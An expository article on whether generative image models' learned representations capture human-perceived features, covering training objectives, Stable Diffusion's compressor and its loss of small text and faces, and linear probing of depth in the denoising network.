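# Do generative models' learned representations capture the features people perceive in data?

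## What a generative model learns, and what it would mean to capture a perceived feature

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, video, sound or text resembling a collection of examples. Developers train it by adjusting its internal settings, often billions of them, to improve a numerical score, called the training objective, on the examples. While processing an image, the network represents it as a set of internal numbers called a latent representation. This representation rarely preserves everything in the image, because training tends to keep whatever helps the score and lose the rest.

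People looking at an image also notice some things and miss others. They see at a glance that a mug is shiny and stands in front of a window, but not that a pixel in the corner has the value 131 and its neighbor 132. A feature is a property that varies across the data, such as depth, gloss or kind of object. A feature is perceived if people's judgments in controlled tests reflect its presence or strength. The features a model keeps are not necessarily the ones people perceive.

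### Three ways to train on one photograph

Suppose the examples include a 512-by-512-pixel color photograph of a glossy blue mug on a wooden table. A computer represents it as 786,432 numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel.

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder squeezes the photograph into a much shorter list of numbers, the code, and the decoder rebuilds a photograph from the code alone. In the simplest version the objective is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. This gives good copies but a poor generator: as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the field, explains, a code picked at random usually decodes to nonsense. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds a second term to fix that. Its encoder outputs a small cloud of possible codes, and training maximizes

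E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where x is the photograph and z a code. The first term measures how well the decoder recovers the photograph from codes in the cloud. The second is a penalty that grows as the cloud q(z | x) moves away from a standard bell-shaped distribution p(z), so that codes drawn from p(z) later decode to something plausible.

Squared error can penalize a change people barely see more than one they easily notice. Suppose the highlight that makes the mug look glossy covers 400 pixels, and the decoder leaves it out, getting each of those pixels wrong by 100 levels. Averaged over all 262,144 pixels, the squared error is about 15. Brightening the whole photograph by four levels, which most people would never notice, gives an error of 16, so the dull mug counts as the better copy. Blur is a standard example. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable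 Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring an image produces a large perceptual change but only a small pixel distance.

A diffusion model learns from the same photograph by way of noise. In the recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the training program picks a step t at random between 1 and 1,000 and computes

noisy image = a × photograph + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1.

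At small t the mug is clearly visible, and at t = 1,000 the image is almost all noise. The network receives the noisy image and t, and estimates the noise. Training minimizes the squared difference between that estimate and the noise the program actually added. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. Large shapes appear first and details last. Flow matching is a similar method that mixes photograph and noise along a straight line and trains the network to estimate the difference between them. *Less Noise, More Motion* (2026) treats the two methods as one family, differing mainly in the noise schedule and in how heavily they weight each step.

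The weight given to each step in training affects both compression and image quality. On small photographs, Ho and colleagues compared the weighting that probability theory prescribes with a simpler one that plays down the nearly clean images. The simpler objective gave slightly worse compression, at most 3.75 bits per number against 3.70. But its images did much better on FID, a score that compares generated and real images through a classifier's internal features: 3.17 against 13.51, where lower is better. Ho and colleagues also found that when their best model stored an image exactly, more than half of the bits described detail that nobody can see.

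A next-token model represents the photograph as a sequence of tokens, much as a sentence is a sequence of words. *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) describes the usual pipeline. An encoder turns the image into a coarse grid of short lists of numbers, a second step replaces each list with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and the program reads the entries row by row as tokens. With the tokenizer used in *NOBLE* (2026), a study of faster training, a 512-pixel image becomes 1,024 tokens, each one of 8,192 possible entries. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token. This loss is one bit when that probability is one half, and 13 bits when the model gives all 8,192 entries equal probability. According to *Beyond Token-Level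 Cross-Entropy* (2026), developers still pretrain most such image generators this way.

Every token counts equally in this loss, whether it covers wood grain or the rim of the mug. Probability placed on a wrong entry also raises the loss by the same amount whether that entry would decode to almost the same patch or put a hole in the mug.

None of these objectives includes a term for what a person would notice. Each trains the model to bring its distribution of outputs closer to the distribution of the training data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* describes perceptual measures as a way to judge samples afterwards. The objective of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, has no such term either. In a GAN, a generator turns a random code into an image, and a second network, rather than a person, tries to tell generated images from real ones.

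Engineers often add a perceptual term to an image compressor's objective, which changes what the compressor drops and can introduce human judgments into training. But a model's representations can match human perception even without such a term. Zhang and colleagues tested networks that had learned only to solve jigsaw puzzles of images, to predict some color channels from others, or to generate images. All of them tracked people's similarity judgments better than pixel distance did. The objective alone therefore does not show what a model has captured, so researchers also have to examine its representations.

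### Where the latent representation sits

In a VAE or a GAN, the obvious place to look is the code, because a single code determines each image, apart from some randomness. In StyleGAN, a well-known GAN, the code is typically about 512 numbers long (Schaerf, 2024, *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space*).

*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-based models, defines the latent space of a next-token model as a family of hidden states through which a sequence of tokens traces a path. Training a model to predict the next token doesn't explicitly constrain how those states lie relative to each other. An image generator trained on tokens has these hidden states as well as the codebook grid.

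Diffusion models are the hard case. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, argues that writers carried the phrase "the latent space" over from GANs and VAEs to a kind of model where several different things compete for the name:

- the noise from which generation starts;
- the encoding of the text prompt;
- in many systems, a compressed image, for instance 64 × 64 × 4 numbers, which a VAE expands into pixels at the end;
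- the activations in each layer of the denoising network, which change at every step, so that a thousand-step run has a thousand versions of each.

Even the narrowest layer of the common U-Net design doesn't restrict information the way a GAN's latent code does. It can hold 1,280 × 8 × 8 numbers, over a hundred times as many as a StyleGAN code, and skip connections carry information around it.

Schaerf sets four criteria for a candidate representation: every point in it should give a sensible image, small moves should make small changes, distances should match the similarity people see, and changing it should visibly change the output. No candidate meets all four. For example, the prompt encoding strongly affects the image, but a point midway between the encodings for a dog and for an astronomer riding a horse produced the interior of a room.

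A layer-swapping experiment supports the same point. Schaerf generated two images in parallel and, at every step, inserted one image's activations at a chosen layer into the generation of the other, then repeated this for each layer. Some layers governed composition, others content, and others color and surface detail, so the mug's outline and its blue color could come from different parts of the network. The depth of the layers with each role differed between models.

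At least when sampling adds no fresh noise, the starting noise and the prompt together determine the image as fully as a GAN code does, but this doesn't help much because neighboring noise patterns soon lead to quite different pictures. Yu and colleagues describe the latent space of visual generators as a fairly smooth, VAE-derived space in which distances carry perceptual meaning, while Schaerf finds the compressed image neither smooth nor organized. Neither is strong evidence about the geometry, because Yu and colleagues' survey makes the remark in passing, without a test, and Schaerf's scoring rests on a handful of example images. The architectural point is better supported, and it means that "the model's latent space encodes depth" is an incomplete claim about a diffusion model unless it specifies a layer and a denoising step.

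### Turning perception into numbers

What people perceive must also be expressed in numbers. The simplest method is to have people rate each image, for gloss for example, and average the ratings. People can also put things in order. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) had 864 participants drag pairs of faces up or down a screen according to how different the two faces in each pair looked.

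Zhang and colleagues used a forced choice, which has no rating scale. They showed people a small image patch with two distorted versions of it and asked which version was closer to the original. People can decide for themselves what counts as close, so the researchers added a test with a right answer. They flashed two patches for a second each and asked whether the patches were the same. Similarity measures that did well on one test also tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.928.

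People disagree with each other, which limits how well any model can agree with them. This limit is called the noise ceiling. Suppose five people judge the mug and split four to one. Under Zhang and colleagues' scoring, a model that sides with the majority scores 80 percent, while another person from the same crowd would score 68 percent on average (0.8² + 0.2²). Over all their test sets, people scored 73.9 percent, image classifiers 67 to 69, and plain pixel distance 63.2. Random guessing scores 50, so even pixel distance does better than chance. A model that always found the majority view would beat a typical person, so 73.9 percent is not a strict maximum.

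Researchers usually estimate the ceiling for ratings by splitting the raters into two groups and correlating the groups' averages. These ceilings vary a lot by feature. In one dataset covered by *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), the correlation between the two groups averaged 0.93 across scales but was only 0.69 for arousal, meaning how stirring an image is. The best model reached 98 percent or more of the ceiling for pleasantness and 56 to 68 percent for arousal, so noisy ratings explain only part of its weaker performance on arousal. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a model whose correlation with people's sense of safety in street images was 0.262, which is poor even against a ceiling of 0.737. That ceiling applies only to the population of raters in that study.

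The comparison also depends on how long people look. *HumanVQA* (2026) measured how closely people and models agreed in which questions about images they got right, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When participants set their own pace, one person agreed with the rest at 0.63 or 0.51, depending on the condition, while the best models reached about 0.4. Disagreement among people cannot explain that gap. With brief displays, though, the human figures fell to 0.37 and 0.39.

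The choice of test images can matter even more. Guo and colleagues compared six networks that had the same architecture but were trained on different tasks. On randomly chosen frontal faces, no two networks differed significantly in how well they predicted people's judgments. When the researchers instead built face pairs on which the networks disagreed, the networks differed clearly and fell further below the ceiling. A good score on random images is therefore weak evidence that a model sees faces as people do.

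### Decodable, used, weighed

"The model captures gloss" can mean at least three things. It can mean that gloss is decodable, so that a separate and usually simple model can predict it from the latent representation. It can mean that the generator uses gloss in making the image. Or it can mean that a change in gloss counts for as much inside the model as it does to a viewer. One of these being true doesn't imply that the others are. Even all three together don't establish that the output depicts a mug, because depicting a mug takes more than looking like one.

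The usual way to test whether a feature is decodable is with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers with the weights fitted to predict the feature. The feature is decodable if the probe predicts it well on images that weren't used for fitting, and if controls rule out the possibility that the probe learned to compute the feature itself.

In an intervention, researchers change the model's internal numbers and check whether the output changes as expected. If moving those numbers in the "glossier" direction makes a generated mug glossier and changes nothing else, the generator uses the information about gloss that they contain.

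A similarity comparison measures the distances between images inside the model, called the representational geometry, and correlates them with people's judgments of how different the same images look. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain that decoding detects which information is present in a representation, while distances show which distinctions it emphasizes.

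Schaerf's 2024 essay describes a method for GANs that combines a probe with an intervention to study color. The probe sorts codes by whether they produce a mainly blue image and fits a boundary between the two groups. The intervention adds the direction that crosses this boundary to any code, which makes the image bluer. In a result Schaerf calls very preliminary, distances between colors inside StyleGAN reflected the similarities people see, but those inside diffusion models did not.

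A feature can be decodable from a model's code even if the model weighs it differently from people. Suppose the code has just two numbers: the brightness of the room, from 0 to 100, and gloss, either 0 or 1. A glossy mug is (50, 1), a matte copy of it is (50, 0), and the glossy mug with the lamp turned up is (60, 1). A probe that reads the second number recovers gloss without error. Yet in the model's code, the glossy mug is at distance 1 from the matte copy and at distance 10 from itself under brighter light. If people see the brighter picture as plainly the same mug and the matte one as the odd one out, then the model gives gloss much less weight relative to brightness than they do.

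Multiplying the second number by 100, however, changes the distances to 100 and 10, which matches the order people gave, without changing the information. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with real networks, keeping the features of image classifiers fixed and fitting only a weight for each channel to human choices. The gain was small on the outputs of real image-processing programs, between 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points. Still, the meaning of a reported agreement with human judgments depends on whether the researchers used the model's distances unchanged or fitted them to people first.

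## What Stable Diffusion's image compressor keeps and drops

Stable Diffusion, an open image generator first released in 2022, denoises compressed codes instead of pixels. An autoencoder, trained beforehand, compresses each training image into a code. The denoising network learns to produce such codes, and the autoencoder's decoder turns a finished code into a picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, known as latent diffusion. The denoising network cannot learn any difference between two photographs with the same code, so the autoencoder sets the first limit on which perceived features the generator can capture.

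The encoder reduces the 512-by-512-pixel photograph of the mug from 786,432 numbers to a 64 × 64 × 4 code of 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. Each position in the code holds four numbers in place of the 192 in an 8-by-8 block of pixels, although the encoder also uses the surrounding pixels to compute them. The ratio compares counts, not file sizes, because the code's entries, unlike pixel values, are not whole numbers between 0 and 255.

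Stable Diffusion's compressor was designed to reduce the computation needed for training. Training the best pixel-based diffusion models took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days, partly because they modeled the invisible detail that Ho and colleagues had measured. Rombach and colleagues proposed to remove such detail first, using a code "perceptually equivalent" to the image, and to leave the generator to learn what images contain. Perceptual equivalence is a claim about what viewers see, but their evidence for the compressor itself was automatic scores and example pictures.

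### The four parts of the loss

In outline, and leaving out some weights, training minimizes

pixel error + perceptual distance + adversarial penalty + 0.000001 × code penalty.

The pixel error compares the copy with the original number by number. It heavily penalizes changes to broad areas of color and brightness or to the position of strong edges, but gives little weight to the mug's small highlight, as calculated earlier. Where the code leaves a detail uncertain, the output with the lowest expected pixel error is a compromise between the possibilities, which looks blurry.

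The perceptual distance measures how much a separate image classifier's activations differ between the original and the copy. These activations respond to edges, textures and parts of objects, so penalizing the differences helps preserve texture and recognizable shape. Rombach and colleagues used LPIPS, the measure that Zhang, Isola and colleagues had fitted to human choices. It is the only part of the loss that uses human judgments.

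The adversarial penalty uses a second network that looks at small patches and is trained to tell originals from copies, as in a GAN. This keeps copies crisp and their local texture realistic, but the second network never compares a patch with its own original, so a crisp letter passes even if it is the wrong letter. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) shows this kind of error in a compressor made for next-token generators. The compressor's copies have sharp but partly wrong detail, including the letters on a sign and the pattern of a knitted fabric. Choosing different tokens for the same decoder kept the structure better but smoothed the fine texture.

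The code penalty is the KL term of the variational autoencoder described earlier, and it does not help preserve any visible feature. In principle it limits how much information the code can carry, so a heavy penalty would make the code lose features. Rombach and colleagues gave it a weight of about one millionth to keep the copies faithful. At that weight, the size of the code probably limits the information much more than the penalty does.

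"High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models" reports tests of several compressors on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. PSNR measures pixel error on a decibel scale, with higher values meaning less error. Reconstruction FID, or rFID, is the FID between the copies and the originals, so lower is better. A 6-fold cut gave a PSNR of 32.5 and an rFID of 0.09, a 16-fold cut gave 27.5 and 0.27, and the 48-fold cut gave 24.2 and 0.90. A PSNR of 24.2 corresponds to a typical error of about 16 levels out of 255.

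The code's size mattered more than its shape until the blocks became too large. Another 48-fold compressor, which stores 16 numbers for each 16-by-16 block, did about equally well (24.1 and 0.87). A third, which stores 64 numbers for each 32-by-32 block, made clearly worse copies (22.3 and 2.04).

Rombach and colleagues then trained generators on codes of different sizes, with the same computing resources for each. After two million steps, the generator working directly on pixels was 38 FID points worse than the one whose code had one position per 8-by-8 block. With 32-by-32 blocks, image quality stopped improving early because the compressor had already discarded too much information. The 48-fold cut was therefore a practical compromise between detail and training compute, rather than a figure derived from a threshold of human vision. Rombach and colleagues warned that the compressor could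 become a bottleneck in tasks that need fine accuracy.

### Why an objective drops features

Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, explains why compression can remove some features completely and keep others almost intact. Suppose an image has three independent features with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and variances of 16, 4 and 0.25. If the code contains nothing about a feature, the decoder's best guess is that feature's average, and the expected squared error equals the variance. Each bit used to encode a feature can reduce that error by at most a factor of four.

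The cheapest way to reduce the total error is to spend every bit where the remaining error is largest. The first bit takes the first feature's error from 16 to 4. Two more bits bring both large features down to 1. If the designer stops at an error level of 1, the third feature has received nothing, because its error was only 0.25 to begin with. The general rule is

bits = max(0, ½ log₂(variance / error level)),

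which gives 2, 1 and 0.

Now suppose that errors on the third feature count 16 times as much. Its weighted variance is 0.25 × 16 = 4, the same as the second feature's, so it gets 1 bit. The total rises from three bits to four. If the budget has to stay at three, the error level must rise to about 1.59, and the other two features lose some precision:

| Variance | Bits, equal weights | Bits, third feature weighted 16 times | The same weights, three bits in total |
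|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

The third feature could be the short stroke that distinguishes an "e" from a "c" in a maker's name printed on the mug. A reader needs the stroke, but it covers few pixels and adds little to the variance of the image, so a compressor trained with an objective that weights all pixels equally drops it first.

We can't use the example to predict which features a particular compressor will lose, because real features are neither independent nor Gaussian, and Stable Diffusion's code has a fixed number of entries rather than a budget in bits. But the example does show that a feature people see easily can get no bits, and that changing the weights is enough to bring it back.

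Something similar happened when Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SpeeDiff*, trained the compressor and the denoising network together and let the denoising loss adjust the encoder. That loss measures errors in the code, and a code that hardly varies is easy to denoise, so the encoder moved toward such codes even with the usual reconstruction terms in place. The denoised codes then matched the originals almost exactly but decoded to poor copies of the images, because the differences that encoded the picture had become too small to affect the denoising loss much. The generator's FID was 33.95 (lower is better). Adding a term that decodes the denoised code and compares the result with the original pixels reduced the FID to 5.79.

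### JPEG and learned compression

JPEG, the common photo format, also drops information, but its designers chose the weights by hand. A JPEG program separates brightness from color and usually stores color at lower resolution, because people see less fine detail in color. It then splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result. In the standard's example table for brightness, the divisor is 16 for the flat pattern and 99 for the finest one, so the finest pattern rounds to zero if its strength is below about 50. People are less sensitive to fine patterns, and the table plays the same role as the error weights in the example above.

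Nobody writes such a table for a learned compressor. What it keeps depends on the training images, the architecture, and the loss. It also depends on how images relate to one another, because a single network encodes all of them and the decoder must be able to tell the code for one mug from the codes for other things. It is therefore too simple to say that JPEG follows human vision while a learned compressor follows the statistics of its data.

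Measurements of human vision influence both JPEG and Stable Diffusion's compressor, and each applies one procedure to every image, but they use those measurements differently. JPEG's designers built in what they knew about people's sensitivity to wave patterns. Stable Diffusion's compressor was trained with a loss that includes a perceptual term, whose weights come from people's judgments about small distorted patches. That term applies the judgments through a classifier's features, and training balances it against the other terms in the loss. Neither set of measurements came from asking people to read small print or recognize a face.

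### Small print and small faces

In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested how well compressors preserve text and faces. They collected 6,000 images containing 76,126 words, from street scenes, receipts and other documents, and 6,398 photographs containing 17,700 faces. They compressed and reconstructed every image. A text-recognition program then read each word in the reconstructed copy, and a word counted as correct only if every character matched, including capitals. They had already removed all words that the program misread in the originals. For faces, a recognition program turned the original and the copy into lists of numbers, and the score was the similarity between the lists, with 1 for a perfect match.

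The test used the compressor from SDXL, Stable Diffusion's 2023 successor, rather than the original, though it produces a code of the same shape. After images were resized to 512 pixels and compressed, the program could read 16.5 percent of words with characters roughly 5 to 10 pixels wide, 62.9 percent of those with characters of 10 to 15 pixels, and 91.2 percent of those with larger characters. When the images were resized to 512 pixels and back without compression, it could read 92.5 percent of the words in the smallest group, so the compressor caused most of the loss.

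At 256 pixels, where Wu and colleagues compared most models, small characters are about 5 to 8 pixels wide and small faces about 25 to 50 pixels:

| Compressor | Numbers in the code | Small words read | All words read | Similarity, small faces | Similarity, all faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-AE | 2,048 | 1.4% | 16.4% | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| SDXL | 4,096 | 6.9% | 34.2% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| VA-VAE | 8,192 | 6.9% | 37.0% | 0.22 | 0.49 |
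| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 16,384 | 36.3% | 67.0% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| FLUX.1 | 16,384 | 50.7% | 75.9% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Resizing only | none | 86.1% | 93.0% | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Larger codes mostly keep more detail. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, a generator from Black Forest Labs, use codes of the same size and differ by 14 points on small words, so training and design also matter. The compressors in video generators also lose small text. At 256 pixels, the one that did best on small text kept 26.9 percent of small words readable, while resizing alone kept 76.1 percent.

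ImageNet contains little writing, so Wu and colleagues tested whether this matters by training one type of compressor with and without 230,000 extra images rich in text. The extra images raised the share of all words read from 3.0 to 3.9 percent with 16-by-16 blocks, and from 26.0 to 27.5 percent with 8-by-8 blocks. Switching to the smaller blocks had a far larger effect. Architecture therefore appears to matter more than data here, at least for this type of network and this amount of added text.

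Standard scores can hide these losses. UniTok, a compressor that produces discrete tokens, kept 13.5 percent of small words readable at 256 pixels, compared with 6.9 percent for SDXL. Yet SDXL scored better on PSNR (22.5 to 21.2), rFID, LPIPS, and SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure. This may be partly because the scores covered both face and text images, and SDXL kept faces better. But SDXL also had the better PSNR on the text images alone (21.7 to 20.6).

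LPIPS can also rank compressors in the wrong order, even though its makers fitted it to human choices. *KVAE* (2026) compares its own compressor with that of FLUX.2, FLUX.1's successor, on 3,042 images of documents. KVAE's compressor did better on PSNR and on a text score based on the number of wrong characters (0.976 to 0.954), but FLUX.2's did better on both LPIPS and FID.

Wu and colleagues further claim that the standard scores don't match people's judgments. They show pairs of copies in which the one with the less legible word or the less faithful face gets the better PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS scores. The examples are striking, but the paper reports no experiment with raters, so how often the scores differ from people's judgments is unknown. Wu and colleagues' own scores rely on recognition programs instead of people, and a copy with legible words but badly wrong colors would still score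 well.

### Compressors built on vision encoders

In 2025 several groups began to replace the compressor's encoder with an existing network trained to analyze images. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, left such encoders unchanged and trained only a decoder. The copies had an rFID (lower is better) of 0.49 with DINOv2, which learned from photographs without labels, and 0.16 with MAE, which learned to fill in hidden patches, compared with 0.62 for Stable Diffusion's compressor. These scores are evidence against many researchers' assumption that such encoders keep the kinds of objects in an image and lose the fine detail.

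For a 256-by-256-pixel image, these codes contain 256 lists of 768 numbers, or 196,608 in all, exactly as many as the image itself. So any detail the encoder loses is lost because of how it learned, not because the codes are too small.

Zheng and colleagues also fitted linear probes to predict which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph showed. The probes were right 84.5 percent of the time on DINOv2's code and about 8 percent of the time on Stable Diffusion's. Stable Diffusion's decoder can still rebuild recognizable objects from its code, so the code must contain much of the information in a form that a linear probe can't use. A feature may therefore be present even when a linear probe can't decode it. The same caution applies to the video codes in a later section, where probes do no better than chance.

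The larger code was harder to generate. A small standard denoising network had an FID of 215.76 on it, compared with 51.74 on Stable Diffusion's code. Zheng and colleagues found that a network narrower than the 768 numbers at each position couldn't learn to reproduce even a single image, because the added noise spreads over all 768 directions. After they widened the network and changed the noise schedule, the FID fell to 1.51. MAE gave the best reconstructions, but DINOv2 gave the best generated images.

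Later work has tried to get the benefits without the size or the loss of detail. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VFM-VAE*, combined features from shallow, middle and final layers of a fixed vision encoder and compressed them into a compact code. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) found that fixed encoders contain the low-level detail, and that combining their last several layers improves reconstruction. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) advises against training the encoder for reconstruction at all, arguing that this isolates codes from one another and makes generation worse. *One Layer Is Enough* (2025) kept reconstruction out of the encoder's training and reported an rFID of 0.68, against 0.28 for VA-VAE, which trains for reconstruction while also matching a vision encoder's features.

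Choosing an image compressor by prompt benchmarks alone can mean losing nearly all small writing. *RoAR-VAE* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained the same text-to-image generator on codes from different compressors and scored how well its images matched their prompts. VTP, a compressor designed to make generation easier, averaged 60.1 over three benchmarks, while FLUX.1's compressor averaged 52.9. But on TokBench's small words at 256 pixels, VTP scored 0.14 percent and FLUX.1's compressor scored 52.1 percent.

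The damage also appears in generated images. *i1* (2026), a study of how to train text-to-image models, compared VA-VAE with the compressor of FLUX.2. They scored almost the same on a benchmark of detailed prompts (85.1 for VA-VAE and 84.7 for FLUX.2), but VA-VAE did worse on a test of writing long texts in images (0.126 against 0.211). *i1* suggests that VA-VAE distorts characters because it was trained on ImageNet, which lacks text-rich images.

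Training on ImageNet alone can't be the whole explanation, because the RoAR-VAE compressor was also trained only on ImageNet, and the program read 69.0 percent of small words in its copies, against 67.3 percent for FLUX.2 and 7.1 percent for VA-VAE. RoAR-VAE's code has four times as many numbers as VA-VAE's. Yue and colleagues trained it so that both the image and a vision encoder's features could be recovered from the code after they added noise to it. Their generator averaged 63.9 on the prompt benchmarks with this code, the highest score in the comparison, so a compressor can keep small print and still make generation easy.

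The newest general figures, from November 2026, depend heavily on the measure. On 5,000 everyday photographs, the compressor in *KVAE-3.0* (2026) scored better than FLUX.2's on PSNR (32.2 against 31.4) but worse on LPIPS (0.026 against 0.017). Among compressors that produce discrete tokens, *PrimiTok* (2026) reports an rFID of 0.31 on ImageNet. Published rFIDs for Stable Diffusion's compressor range from 0.61 to 0.90, so small differences between papers mean little. *Self-Reconstruction Dynamics for Autoencoder Reconstruction Refinement* (2026) warns against comparing rFIDs computed on different numbers of images.

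### Generators that work on pixels

The alternative is to have no separate compressor. The survey *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes generators that take in a noisy image, group its pixels into patches, and output pixels, with all parts trained together. The earliest diffusion models also worked on pixels, but at high resolution they needed a lot of computation and were hard to train. According to *PixelU* (2026), one change that helped was having the network predict the clean image rather than the difference between noise and image. The clean image is easier to predict because clean images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, while noise fills all of it.

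Slow training is still an obstacle to working directly with pixels. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that large models learn substantially more slowly from pixels than from compressed codes. It recommends training on codes first and switching to pixels later.

A pixel-based generator can in principle learn every stroke in its training images, because no compressor has removed any beforehand. It may still miss some if its loss averages squared error over all pixels. An error in the stroke that separates an "e" from a "c" then adds as little to the loss as it did to the compressor's pixel term, and the network may use its limited capacity for larger features instead.

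## Scene depth inside an image generator

Stable Diffusion's compressor limits what its denoising network can learn, but the network may compute features that the compressed code doesn't contain in any simple form. Depth, the distance from the viewer to each visible surface, is a good test case. The first version of Stable Diffusion learned from pictures and captions, without depth measurements, yet its pictures usually look like views of a solid scene. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether the network represents depth while generating a picture, and whether it uses that representation.

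### Reading depth from the activations

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures with version 1.4, each from a different prompt and starting noise, in 15 denoising steps. They discarded violent and sexual images, visibly corrupted ones, pictures without depth such as black-and-white comic art, and pictures with no identifiable main object. They used 246 of the remaining 617 pictures to fit probes and 371 to test them.

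Distances in a generated scene can't be measured directly, so the labels came from two other networks. MiDaS estimates relative depth from a single image. TRACER separates the salient object, the one that stands out most to a viewer, from the background.

The activations came from the denoising network's 16 self-attention layers, in which every position in the picture can draw on information from all the others. Some of these layers divide the picture into a grid of 16 by 16 positions and hold 1,280 numbers for each. The depth probe for such a layer is a single weighted sum, with the same weights at every position:

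estimated depth = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₂₈₀h₁₂₈₀,

where the h's are the activations at that position and the w's are the weights. Fitting adjusts the weights until the estimates, enlarged to the size of the picture, come as close as possible to MiDaS's depth maps for the training pictures. The probe for the main object computes two sums at each position, one for "object" and one for "background", and the larger one decides. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every layer and every step, 240 for each feature.

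They scored the main object with the Dice coefficient: twice the area shared by the probe's outline and TRACER's, divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. For depth they used the root-mean-square error, where lower is better. Relative depth has no natural unit, so the error means little without the baselines beside it:

| Source of the activations | Object, step 5 | Object, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
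|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Image compressor | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights | not reported | 0.30 | not reported | 0.95 |

The figures for the denoising network come from layers in its second half. At the last step, the three second-half layers with a 16-by-16 grid had depth errors between 0.47 and 0.52. Two first-half layers with the same grid had errors of 0.52 and 0.56, and the narrowest layer, with an 8-by-8 grid, had an error of 0.59. Convolutional layers, which combine only neighboring positions, generally did worse.

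Probes could decode both features early, with scores rising steeply over the first five steps and then leveling off. By step 2 a probe could outline the main object, and by step 5 another gave the layout of a hotel room, although the pictures decoded at those steps were still mostly noise. TRACER couldn't find the objects in such pictures, and MiDaS failed on the hotel room until step 11. The probes' targets were the labels of the finished picture, so the probes were predicting where things would end up. This fits the coarse-to-fine order of denoising. Chen and colleagues judged that a person couldn't yet make out the scene by looking at the pictures themselves, not by testing viewers.

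### When the probe does the work

A probe is a trained model, so a good score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents. MiDaS computes depth from pixels, so a probe as large as MiDaS could "decode" depth from the raw pixels of a photograph. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A weighted sum is far less flexible than MiDaS, but with 1,280 weights it can still pick up accidental correlations.

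Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to give the probe a second task with meaningless labels. They tested probes that predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to memorize which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes scored nearly the same on parts of speech, but the neural network's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

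Control tasks also have a weakness, because a representation can contain information about labels even when they are random, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out. A representation that identifies the word already determines its label, so a high control score doesn't necessarily mean that the probe learned the labels itself.

A second remedy is to probe a network with the same architecture but random weights, as Chen and colleagues did. The large gap in the table means that their probes depended on something the network had learned, but it doesn't measure how much of the score simpler information could have produced. Position in the frame is an obvious example of such information, because the ground at the bottom of a picture is usually nearer than whatever is at the top. Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that the probes had memorized locations, given the variety of objects and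 scenes, but they reported no probe that used position alone.

Conditional probing, introduced by Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, addresses this directly. It requires two probes, one that receives only a baseline B and one that receives B together with the activations H:

gain = score(B and H) − score(B).

This differs from subtracting the baseline's score from the activations' score. Suppose position alone gives the right depth order for 70 out of 100 pairs of regions, and the activations alone for 60, including all 30 that position gets wrong. Subtraction gives −10, as if the activations added nothing to position. But a probe that combines the two could get all 100 right, 30 more than position alone.

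Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds that how high a score is also depends on the range of scores possible. Garg's measure is (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor), where the floor is what simple inputs predict and the ceiling is what the full input could predict. A score of 0.6 covers a quarter of the range if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, but five sixths if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.7.

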